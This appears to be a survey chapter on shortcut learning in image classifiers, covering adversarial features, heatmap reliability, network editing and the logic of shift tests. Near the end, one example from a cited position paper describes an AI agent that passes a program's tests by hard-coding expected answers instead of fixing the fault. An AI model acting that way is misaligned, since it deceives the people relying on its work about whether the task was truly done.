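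### Training on images that look mislabelled

The shortcuts described so far are ones people can see, such as a background, but networks also respond to patterns that people can't see. An *adversarial example* is an image with a tiny change, often invisible, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes exploit patterns that really do predict the label, which they call *non-robust features* because a small change to the image can reverse them. Many researchers had previously regarded the mistakes as defects in the networks.

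In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each of a set of ordinary photographs slightly until a trained network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the photograph with that answer. A picture might still look exactly like a dog but have the label "cat". The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes the result as a dataset in which only the non-robust features are informative. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

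In one version of the dataset, each new label was chosen at random. In the other, each class was replaced with the next one on the list, so every dog got the same wrong label. A network that learned to recognise dogs from the second version would mislabel every ordinary photograph of a dog.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
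| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class replaced by the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be about 10% accurate, so the invisible changes must have carried information about the real classes. The training data would look mislabelled to a person, yet networks could learn from it to classify ordinary photographs.

The journal *Distill* published several replies later in 2019. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version, the altered pictures contained traces of features that people could recognise, which probably contributed to the 63.3%. He found little sign of this in the other version, so the 43.7% is better evidence. Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just defects, by constructing ones that fooled one network but not others. New networks trained on those didn't learn to classify ordinary photographs. The claim in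 the paper's title is therefore true of only some adversarial examples.

The experiment suggests that features people don't use are not always faults in the data. A faint texture may be as informative about cats as their ears are. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the original training photographs, so some of the invisible patterns could be traces of a camera or of image compression that happen to go with certain classes. Such patterns would raise the score but wouldn't hold in photographs from elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to test the same networks on photographs from an independent source.

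### What it can mean for data to cause a shortcut

An obvious objection to *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* and its title is that if the background were not correlated with the bird, there would be no shortcut to learn. The paper's first theorem assumes a strong correlation, with exceptions making up less than a tenth of the examples. Rebalancing the data also often works, as it did with the hospitals' disease rates and the Waterbirds backgrounds.

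Puli and colleagues' own results provide similar evidence. A network trained with one of their new losses reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA photographs and 89% on a version with equal-sized groups. Balancing the groups therefore raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with about 7 from changing the loss on the original data. They don't report accuracy with the ordinary loss on the balanced photographs, so it is unclear how much the new loss would add there.

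Whether rebalancing works can also depend on the training method. An engineer can discard examples until the groups are equal, or keep them all and give the rare ones more weight. Puli and colleagues point out that weighting leads to the same max-margin solution as unweighted training, because that solution depends only on which examples need a margin of 1, not on their weights. Discarding examples can change the solution, but the smaller dataset is easier to memorise.

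It is therefore often impossible to say what share of a shortcut comes from the data. In the 300-number simulation, changing the loss removed the failure while leaving the correlation in place. Removing the correlation should also work, since the first number would then not help predict the labels. If either change alone prevents the failure, dividing the blame into percentages makes no more sense than asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

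Some datasets can leave more room than others for the training method to affect which rule a classifier learns. Photographs with surgeons' ink marks are an extreme case, where the method makes little difference. D'Amour and colleagues class the marks as a structural problem, because they may reflect something a doctor knows about the patient that the photograph doesn't otherwise show. The most accurate possible classifier for those photographs would use the ink, so a better training method for the same task would also produce a classifier that uses it.

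In the stars-and-moons example, position and shape fitted every training image equally well, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. In the simulation, about 100 of the 1,000 examples contradicted the shortcut and none contradicted the stable feature, so the data were enough for a training method to find the better rule. Blaming the data is least convincing in the simulation, even though the shortcut couldn't have existed without the correlation.

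The claim that the data caused a shortcut can be understood to mean that the same training method would have produced a classifier that didn't rely on the correlation if the dataset hadn't contained it. Zech and colleagues tested a claim of this kind when they changed the disease rates. The training method also caused the shortcut if a different method would have avoided it on the same data. Which cause matters more to an engineer depends on what they can change. Balancing CelebA requires knowing that gender is the problem and having enough photographs of blond men. Using a new loss requires neither, but so far it corrects fewer of the errors.

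## Looking inside the network to check an inferred rule

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the images or the training and then looked at a network's answers. They can also examine the network itself, which could suggest a feature that nobody had thought to test or confirm that a suspected feature changes the answers. Few methods do both, and the most popular method, the heatmap, is often unreliable even for suggesting features.

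### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

The simplest heatmaps, or saliency maps, measure how much the score for a class, f(x), would change if each pixel changed slightly:

importance of pixel p = |∂f(x)/∂x_p|

SmoothGrad takes the change in the classifier's output per small change in each pixel and averages it over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages it over a series of images between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the photograph and the blank image.

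Other explanation methods don't use heatmaps. In concept activation, the user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a program estimates how strongly the score for a class depends on that concept. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all of these on networks with planted shortcuts in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The networks sorted hand X-rays by bone age, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. To create the shortcuts, the researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

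To check that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut only if more than 85% of those images moved to the class linked to the signal. For comparison, they used networks for which fewer than 10% moved. This check is a shift test, and it let the researchers know which networks relied on the shortcut, which people who use explanations normally don't know.

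They then compared the heatmaps for tagged X-rays with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity for hand X-rays, where 1 means identical.

| Heatmap method | Network that used the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

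The heatmaps highlighted the tag in both cases, so anyone who saw only the second network's heatmap might have wrongly concluded that it used a shortcut. Guided backpropagation was the best method for finding a real shortcut, but it also came closest to indicating one that wasn't there.

On X-rays without a tag, the two networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39) for three of the four methods. But a user with only one network couldn't make this comparison, and a difference between heatmaps wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

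Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for them. Testing the usual clinical concepts gave no sign of a problem. Training-point ranking put more tagged images near the top when the network used the tag, but the user had to start from a tagged image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

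| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly concluded that no explanation led people who had not been warned to reject the faulty network. Heatmaps and concept activation did make people more doubtful of it, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound network's. In the wolf and husky experiment, most students noticed the snow once they saw the explanations, but the researchers had picked example mistakes that pointed to it.

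### Highlighting what stands out

Heatmaps may highlight a tag simply because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. A third had no watermarks.

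The networks trained on the first set had learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new photographs with the same link between watermark and animal, but 0.79 when half the photographs of each animal had the watermark. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 in both cases.

The researchers then applied five heatmap methods and calculated

relative importance = average importance in the watermark's area / average importance in the whole image

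The relative importance was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever set the network had trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between networks from the first two sets. Networks that had never trained on watermarks gave them the most importance. A simple edge detector, which involves no trained network, highlighted the watermark in much the same way.

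In another test, Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that represent brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. The photographs contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. This arbitrary choice of encoding may have mattered because some heatmap methods multiply by the pixel's value.

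One of those two methods was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that drew attention to the copyright tag in the horse images. The conclusions about that tag and about the markers on COVID-19 X-rays still hold, because tests with edited images also support them.

Clark and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against a class, so their results might understate what a heatmap with that detail would show. A watermark can also affect a network's calculation without being a shortcut. If it covers a cat's ear, the network may need to detect the watermark to discount it. A heatmap that highlighted the watermark would then accurately reflect the calculation, but a person could easily misread it as evidence of a shortcut.

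Some engineers train networks to produce heatmaps that highlight the object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tried this on pictures of clothes with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner. Penalising heatmaps that failed to highlight the clothes put up to 14 percentage points more of the importance on the clothes, on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the label, average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the pictures that showed only the clothes improved it by up to 4.8 points. A heatmap can therefore become much more convincing while the network's rule hardly changes.

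### Fifty pixels of a frog

A different approach is to look for the smallest part of an image that a network needs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for a minimal set of pixels S such that

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, f_c is the network's confidence in class c, and τ is a threshold such as 99%. To find S, a program repeatedly masks the pixel whose masking leaves f_c highest.

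On CIFAR-10, the researchers used this procedure to keep 5% of each image, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks were far more accurate, and the table shows the accuracy of one design, ResNet-20.

| Pixels kept | Trained on whole images | Trained on images with the same share of pixels |
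|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, selected by the procedure | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, selected at random | 10.0% | 50.3% |

On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on a selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a network that used whole photographs. The selected pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they followed the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

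An ordinary test set can't reveal that a network relies on such patterns. These patterns occur in the test images too, like the meadows behind the cows, so the network would score as well as one that recognised frogs.

Carter and colleagues take the second column of results as proof that the selected pixels are real patterns in the dataset. This is less certain, because the program that selected them had access to the whole image and to the first network's answer. Suppose someone underlines 50 letters in a detective novel that spell the murderer's name. Anyone who sees only those letters can name the murderer, but the information comes from the choice of letters. In the same way, a new network could learn to recover the first network's answer from which pixels remain. Keeping the same pixel positions in every image would rule this out. The 50.3% for random pixels doesn't have this problem,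 and it shows that scattered pixels do contain a lot of information.

The selected pixels also depend heavily on the network. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own selections correctly, but another ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Even if 51 pixels are enough for a network, it may use many others when it has the whole image. The method therefore neither gives researchers a feature they can name nor confirms what the network normally uses. It does show that a network can give a correct and confident answer without anything a person would recognise.

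### Editing the response to snow

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the network and checking whether its predictions change as expected. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, did this with a VGG network that often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They wanted one of its layers to respond to snow on a road the way it responds to the road itself.

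In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. Let k be the layer's input for a patch of snowy road, and v its usual output for ordinary road. The edited weights are

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now treats snow as road. If an input is at right angles to k, so that it shares nothing with the snow pattern, the added term is zero and the output stays the same. The actual method also handles more complicated layers and limits side effects by accounting for which other inputs are common.

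The researchers made the edit using one photograph of a police van, with the road replaced by a snowy texture. On real photographs of vehicles in snow, the edited network made fewer mistakes on several kinds of vehicle, not only police vans. Ordinary retraining on the same altered photograph didn't help. Among 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, the edit reduced the number classified correctly only from 227 to 224.

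This is good evidence that the network's response to snow caused some of the original mistakes. If the only problem had been that snow hid the wheels, changing how one layer responds to snowy ground should have made little difference. But the edit doesn't show that the network had learned a false rule about snow from its training data, because snowy roads may just have been unfamiliar. It is also unclear whether the network was responding to snow or to any large pale area, much as a test with cows on grass can't show whether a network relies on grass or on the color green.

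Santurkar and colleagues searched for other features that affected the network's accuracy. They used a program to find regions such as grass, sea or road in ordinary photographs and repaint them in another style. Repainting the grass lowered the network's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but did not affect its accuracy on collies. Its accuracy on bridegrooms depended partly on the dresses in the photographs.

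These repainted photographs suggest possible causes and provide evidence about them, but only for features the program can find and name. Using a single style could also misrepresent how much the network relies on a feature. For damselflies, giving the surrounding plants a floral pattern did 15% more harm than making them look snowy.

### Where a shortcut sits

If a shortcut had a fixed place in the network, engineers could repair only that place. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a place by dividing networks into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on images with a planted shortcut and the others on matching images without it.

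The Waterbirds images without the shortcut had random backgrounds, while nearly all the backgrounds in the other set matched the bird. The table gives ResNet-18's error rates on new images with random backgrounds. The middle two rates were calculated from the published results.

| First five blocks trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | Random backgrounds | 2.1% |
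| Random backgrounds | Matching backgrounds | About 2% |
| Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | About 7.5% |
| Matching backgrounds | Matching backgrounds | 18.2% |

Training only the last layer on random backgrounds removed about two-thirds of the extra error, which fits the earlier success of last-layer retraining. Training only the earlier blocks on random backgrounds removed nearly all of it. The failure required both the last layer and the earlier blocks, so it makes little sense to locate the shortcut in just one of them.

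Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar pattern in other networks and datasets. The earlier blocks mostly added information about the shortcut, and the later ones mostly lost information about the object. Because the researchers controlled what each block trained on, the experiment provides causal evidence about how a network comes to rely on a known shortcut. It can't reveal an unknown shortcut, because it requires a version of the training data without the shortcut.

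### Several shortcuts at once

A network may also use different shortcuts for different images, which an average over the whole dataset could hide. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* describes a way to separate these shortcuts using three networks: the suspected network, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds. For each image, a program looks for regions where the suspected network's heatmap resembles the attribute network's in ways that the balanced network's heatmap doesn't explain. It then groups images with similar results.

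The groups helped to find mistakes. The researchers used them to pick out the riskiest fifth of new images, which contained well over a fifth of the errors. It is less clear that the highlighted regions contained the shortcut. In Waterbirds, covering the regions linked to the bird lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the regions linked to the background raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but the gap between the best and worst groups, which should have narrowed if those regions contained the shortcut, grew by 1.7 points.

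Changing the network's internal responses worked better. When the researchers weakened responses in the background regions and strengthened them in the bird regions, the gap narrowed by 5.4 points and accuracy rose by 3.7. But strengthening the response to the bird could help whether or not the other regions contained the shortcut. A region can also score highly because both networks gave it *less* importance than expected. The researchers warn against assuming that the maps show the true causes. The method is most useful for suggesting which images and regions to examine once someone already suspects a particular attribute.

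Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, compared a network's internal responses to training and test images. For each channel k, one of the filters in a late layer, they multiplied its average response by its effect on the score for the correct class. The resulting list of contributions, p, is the image's *decision pattern*. They compared it with the average pattern p̄ for training images of the same class:

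shift = 1 − cos(p, p̄)

The shift is 0 if the channels contribute in the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions change. Across several networks and datasets, images with a larger shift tended to have a larger error than the training images, with correlations of at least 0.78. Some of this correlation is built in, because the contributions roughly add up to the class score, which also helps determine the error.

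When the researchers blurred test images or changed their contrast, the shifts generally became larger. A network trained on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label instead produced several separate clusters of shifts when tested on randomly coloured digits. Deng and colleagues think each colour triggered its own decision pattern. Several clusters might therefore indicate a shortcut, but a researcher couldn't tell from them that the shortcut was colour. The calculation also requires the correct label for each test image, and a researcher who has those labels could simply count the mistakes.

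### Predicting the rule before the test

The most direct way to test whether a network's internal patterns reveal a rule is to use those patterns to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 small networks that classified sequences of brackets rather than images.

Each training sequence fitted two rules equally well. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary sequences. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers used a shift test of 1,000 sequences that,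 like "())(", only the counting rule accepts.

These networks contain attention heads, components that set the weight given to each symbol. In some networks, a head consistently distinguished the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. The researchers identified these heads using only ordinary sequences, and networks with them were more likely to follow the nesting rule in the shift test.

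To test whether the heads carried out the nesting rule, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of nesting head then followed the rule less often, as expected if those heads carried it out. Networks with another type followed it *more* often, so those heads had been hindering it. In a second task, turning English statements into questions, an internal pattern again predicted the rule, but removing it barely changed the networks' behaviour. A pattern can therefore be a useful sign of a rule without being part of how the network applies it.

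Removing a pattern can also give a false negative. Spreading the attention evenly in the bracket networks had large effects in the shift test, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who had checked only ordinary sequences might have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to anticipate failures, but it can't yet replace shift tests. The researchers knew both possible rules in advance, and they used the shift test to learn which internal patterns went with which rule. An engineer with a single photograph classifier usually has neither a short list of possible rules nor hundreds of similar networks to compare.

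The bracket networks also show that a shift test can correctly identify how a network treats unfamiliar data without identifying the rule behind its ordinary accuracy. Some of the simplest networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar sequences. They accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. That rule would have been only 75% accurate on ordinary sequences, where the same networks scored at least 99%, so they can't have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

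## What a drop in accuracy does and does not imply

In the bracket experiment, networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary sequences followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. This can happen with any classifier f, because its accuracy on a test set T, written A_T(f), is only an average over T.

A classifier that gets 80 of 100 images right could have made its 20 mistakes on any of about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of images. Two classifiers that give the same answer to every test image may still differ on other images. With two labels and only ten untested images, 1,024 mappings from images to labels would fit the same test results. Two classifiers can also compute the same mapping in different ways.

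A drop in accuracy is the difference between two of these averages, A_S(f) − A_T(f), where S is the ordinary test set. It therefore leaves the same questions open, and it also depends on every way the images in S differ from those in T. This is why the background rule and the body rule for cows and camels could have the same drop even though only one used the background.

Other kinds of evidence narrow the possibilities at different points.

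| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on another dataset | How often the classifier is right on those images | Which difference between the datasets mattered |
| A paired edit, which changes one feature of an image | Whether the mapping depends on that feature in those images | Side effects of the edit, and all other images |
| A factorial design, which crosses every value of several features | How the mapping combines those features | Features that nobody varied |
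| An intervention on the network | Whether one part of the computation affects the answers | What feature that part responds to |

A paired edit can mislead when features interact. Suppose a network recognises 95% of upright chairs in living rooms and 93% in gardens, and 90% of upside-down chairs in living rooms and 60% in gardens. Someone who tested only upright chairs would conclude that gardens lower accuracy by two points, but for upside-down chairs the drop is 30 points. A factorial design would reveal this difference because it includes all four combinations, though the number of images grows quickly as features are added. The 215,040 rendered pictures in *PUG* cover five features, and adding a sixth with ten values would take more than two million.

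### A shortcut that the network did not use

Even when a classifier's accuracy drops and its training data has a known flaw, we can infer the wrong rule for how it classifies images. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. Each drawing had one main outline of three to nine straight lines, either closed or open, with distracting lines around it. The network was 99.95% accurate on new drawings of the same kind. They then tested it on 15 variations of the drawings without retraining it. It still did well when the outline had more sides or the distracting lines were removed, but its accuracy fell to about chance for some changes in the width or colour of the lines.

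This looks like a shortcut, and the drawings did contain one. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, was almost 90% accurate. Its heatmaps showed that it detected short lines with a loose end. The distracting lines were all long, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to an open outline.

Funke and colleagues then tested both networks on drawings in which the distracting lines were often short too. The patch network failed, as expected, but the ResNet-50 still did well, so it can't have relied heavily on the same clue. The rule it used remains unknown. Its failures also don't prove that it hadn't learned to detect closed outlines, since it might detect them reliably only in lines like those it trained on.

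### Rival explanations and their controls

Before attributing a drop to a particular feature, researchers need to consider at least five explanations.

| Possible cause | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| The new images are harder | Compare images that people find equally easy, using fresh ratings |
| The new labels are wrong more often | Have people relabel both test sets without knowing the classifier's answers |
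| Editing damaged the images | Make the same kind of edit without changing the feature |
| The images no longer contain enough information | Test people, or a network trained on the altered images |
| The classifier relies on the named feature | Change only that feature and check that the answers stay the same |

Fresh ratings matter because noisy ones can hide a difference in difficulty, as they did for ImageNet-v2.

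Wrong labels in a new test set can lower a classifier's measured accuracy even if it performs equally well on both sets. Suppose it names the object correctly in 90% of images in each set, but a random 10% of the new labels are wrong. If its answers never match a wrong label, its measured accuracy on the new set falls to 81%. Relabelling only its apparent mistakes would not be a fair check, because that can only raise its score, and some of the answers marked correct may be wrong too.

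If people or a retrained network can still recognise the objects, enough information remains in the images. Failing this control doesn't prove that the information is lost, because the images may still contain patterns that another classifier could use. Researchers who compare two features also need to remove a similar amount of each, as Jiang and colleagues tried to do for shape and texture.

If the answers don't change in the last control, the network did not rely on the grass in the photographs tested, but it may still do so in others. Like the background rule, it may need the grass only when the cow is hard to make out.

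### Firestone on fair tests

Several critics from psychology and philosophy have examined similar inferences in a related debate over whether neural networks process images as people do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows linguistics' distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control to act on it.

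A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and networks need the same care. In one experiment, people could recognise objects in small patches of a photograph, but their accuracy fell sharply once the patches shrank below a critical size. The accuracy of networks declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But the patches had come from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks,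 the networks' accuracy also fell sharply at a critical size.

The distinction is harder to apply when a fairer test involves more training. Firestone points out that networks can classify by shape, since they do so when trained on repainted photographs. But retraining changes a network's weights, whereas the baby who watches a floating object is the same baby who dropped the toy. The experiment therefore shows that the design can learn to use shape, but leaves open whether the original network had learned to. Kirichenko and colleagues' repair of the last layer is closer to a test of competence, because it left the network's features unchanged. For anyone who has to use a classifier as it is, a missed cow is still an error, whatever the network could do under a fairer test.

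Even fair tests don't always settle whether a failure reflects a deep difference between networks and people. Nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. Firestone considered this a deep difference, since none of the usual constraints explained it. The experimenters had suggested that networks needed feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues concluded that feedback might not be necessary for such tasks, but Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues write in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that networks succeed at them only when the test images resemble the training images.

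People can also be biased in what they count as the simpler explanation. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its behaviour. This sensibly guards against reading too much into a high score, but one can devise a shortcut explanation for almost any failure. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes the opposite mistake, "anthropofabulation", or scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

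### Bowers and colleagues on controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to benchmarks that average results over many kinds of image. These benchmarks measure how well a network predicts human errors or brain activity, but not which image features the predictions depend on. Some of the underlying experiments varied one feature at a time, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings, but the benchmarks averaged over these conditions.

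They describe simulations that show how misleading such a score can be. A common method takes every pair of images and measures how differently a system responds to the two. If D_A and D_B are the resulting tables of differences for two systems, then

similarity = correlation between D_A and D_B

The simulations used a network trained on photographs in which a small patch of pixels revealed the category. When categories that produced similar responses in a monkey's brain also had patches close together, the network's responses matched the monkey's about as well as those of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The network scored high because of where the patches were placed.

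Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one variable at a time. By this standard, an overall drop in accuracy on ObjectNet is weak evidence about which features a classifier uses, while the effect of moving the copyright tag from an image of a horse to an image of a sports car is strong evidence.

A good reply is that influences on vision, such as background and orientation, may interact. An experiment that varied only the background of upright chairs would miss the effect of a garden on the upside-down chairs. Some commentators also argued that decades of laboratory studies had produced isolated findings instead of models that work on natural images. Bowers and colleagues answered that without controlled experiments, researchers would end up with models they can't explain. But they accepted that natural images have so many features that good controls are hard to design.

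Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) also reply, in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about computation, so researchers can reject one network that fails without rejecting the whole approach. Bowers and colleagues say they never proposed abandoning networks. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agree that networks often match human accuracy while using different strategies from humans, and report that this mismatch is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate.

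### Guest and Martin on the direction of the inference

Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers often commit a logical fallacy when they conclude that a model must work as people do because it matches human behaviour. The reverse inference, that a model which works as people do should match their behaviour, is more plausible. But a match doesn't prove that the model works that way, just as a clockwork clock and a digital one can show the same time while working differently.

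If a network relies on the background, its accuracy should fall when the background changes. Such a drop is usually taken to show that the network relies on the background, but it doesn't prove this.

The obvious reply is that scientists rarely deal in proofs. They ask how much a result should change their confidence, and an expected result can make a hypothesis more probable. Guest and Martin respond that probabilistic reasoning still requires the right connection between the hypothesis and the evidence. Bayes' rule makes both points precise. Let R be the hypothesis that the network relies on the background:

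odds of R after the drop = odds of R before × P(drop | R) / P(drop | not R)

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 50% chance that a network relies on the background, and that a network that does so has a 95% chance of losing accuracy on the new photographs. If the photographs are so different that 90% of networks that don't rely on the background would also lose accuracy, a drop raises the probability that this network relies on it only to about 51%. If the test changes only the background, and just 5% of networks that don't rely on it would lose accuracy, a drop raises that probability to 95%.

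Bowers and colleagues call for "severe" tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. According to a post on Mayo's blog (Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026)), the data must agree with a claim, and the method must have been capable of revealing the claim to be false. A drop in accuracy on a much harder dataset fails the second requirement, since nearly every network's accuracy would drop.

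### What failures can establish

A single failure can still disprove some claims. If someone claims that a classifier follows the intended rule on every photograph of a cow, one correctly labelled cow that it misses refutes the claim. No number of successes could prove it. For example, a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 random images all right.

Few people expect a classifier, or a person, to be right about every photograph, so it is more useful to ask how often a classifier fails and on which images. Shift tests can give a distorted answer because of how researchers choose them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that are difficult for most current models, which is a good way to find weaknesses in limited time but makes the average drop across published tests a poor guide to the average drop in use.

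Predicting failures doesn't always require knowing their cause. A linear fit between models' scores on the old and new ImageNet test sets predicted their accuracy on the new one without any information about the features they use. Likewise, a hospital can decide whether to use a classifier by measuring its accuracy on the hospital's own X-rays. But the prediction may stop working when something relevant changes, such as the scanner, and an engineer who doesn't know the cause of the failures won't know which changes to watch for.

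Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, defend the study of behaviour more broadly. They focus on AI agents, which take a series of actions, and class image classifiers among simpler "static" systems. In one of their examples, two agents each change a program so that it passes all its tests, but one fixes the underlying fault while the other hard-codes the expected answers for the cases that used to fail.

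They say that a score M fails to *identify* a property φ if two systems can have the same score but differ in that property:

M(A) = M(B), but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

They propose another behavioural test, one whose results differ whenever the property does. For the two agents, this could mean examining the changes each one made to the program. They regard work on a model's internal mechanisms as complementary. Such work can support strong claims about causes inside the system, but these claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings.

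For image classifiers, the property could be reliance on the background, and the further test could be a background swap. The definition only requires that test results differ whenever the property does. Results may also differ for other reasons. For example, a classifier that did badly after the swap might just be worse at handling pasted edges. To infer the property from the result, researchers also need the controls for rival explanations.

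### Whether the feature is a fault

Suppose the controls all succeed, and a network clearly relies on the metal tokens in its chest X-rays. Bell and Wang point out at least four possible objections to this reliance: the token is irrelevant to pneumonia, the rule may fail at other hospitals, a doctor wouldn't use it, and patients could be harmed. Of the papers they read, 28% objected to harmful correlations and 18% to correlations that a person wouldn't use.

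The objections need different tests. Results from another hospital are relevant to whether the rule generalises, but they don't show whether a doctor would use it. To assess harm, researchers would have to find out which patients the network misses and what happens to them.

A correlation can also be useful without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Shining a lamp on the sea wouldn't raise the tide, but a program could still use the brightness of the night to predict the tide. Any correlation fails in some possible set of images, so researchers can't require a rule that generalises everywhere and have to decide which images matter.

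Whether a rule works on a chosen set of images is a question of fact. Suppose a network identifies animals in camera-trap pictures partly by recognising the location and guessing the species most common there. If a park never moves its cameras and only wants most of its pictures labelled correctly, this rule may help. If the park wants to know whether a new species has arrived, the same rule is a serious fault even though the cameras haven't moved, because the network will tend to mistake the new animals for species already there.
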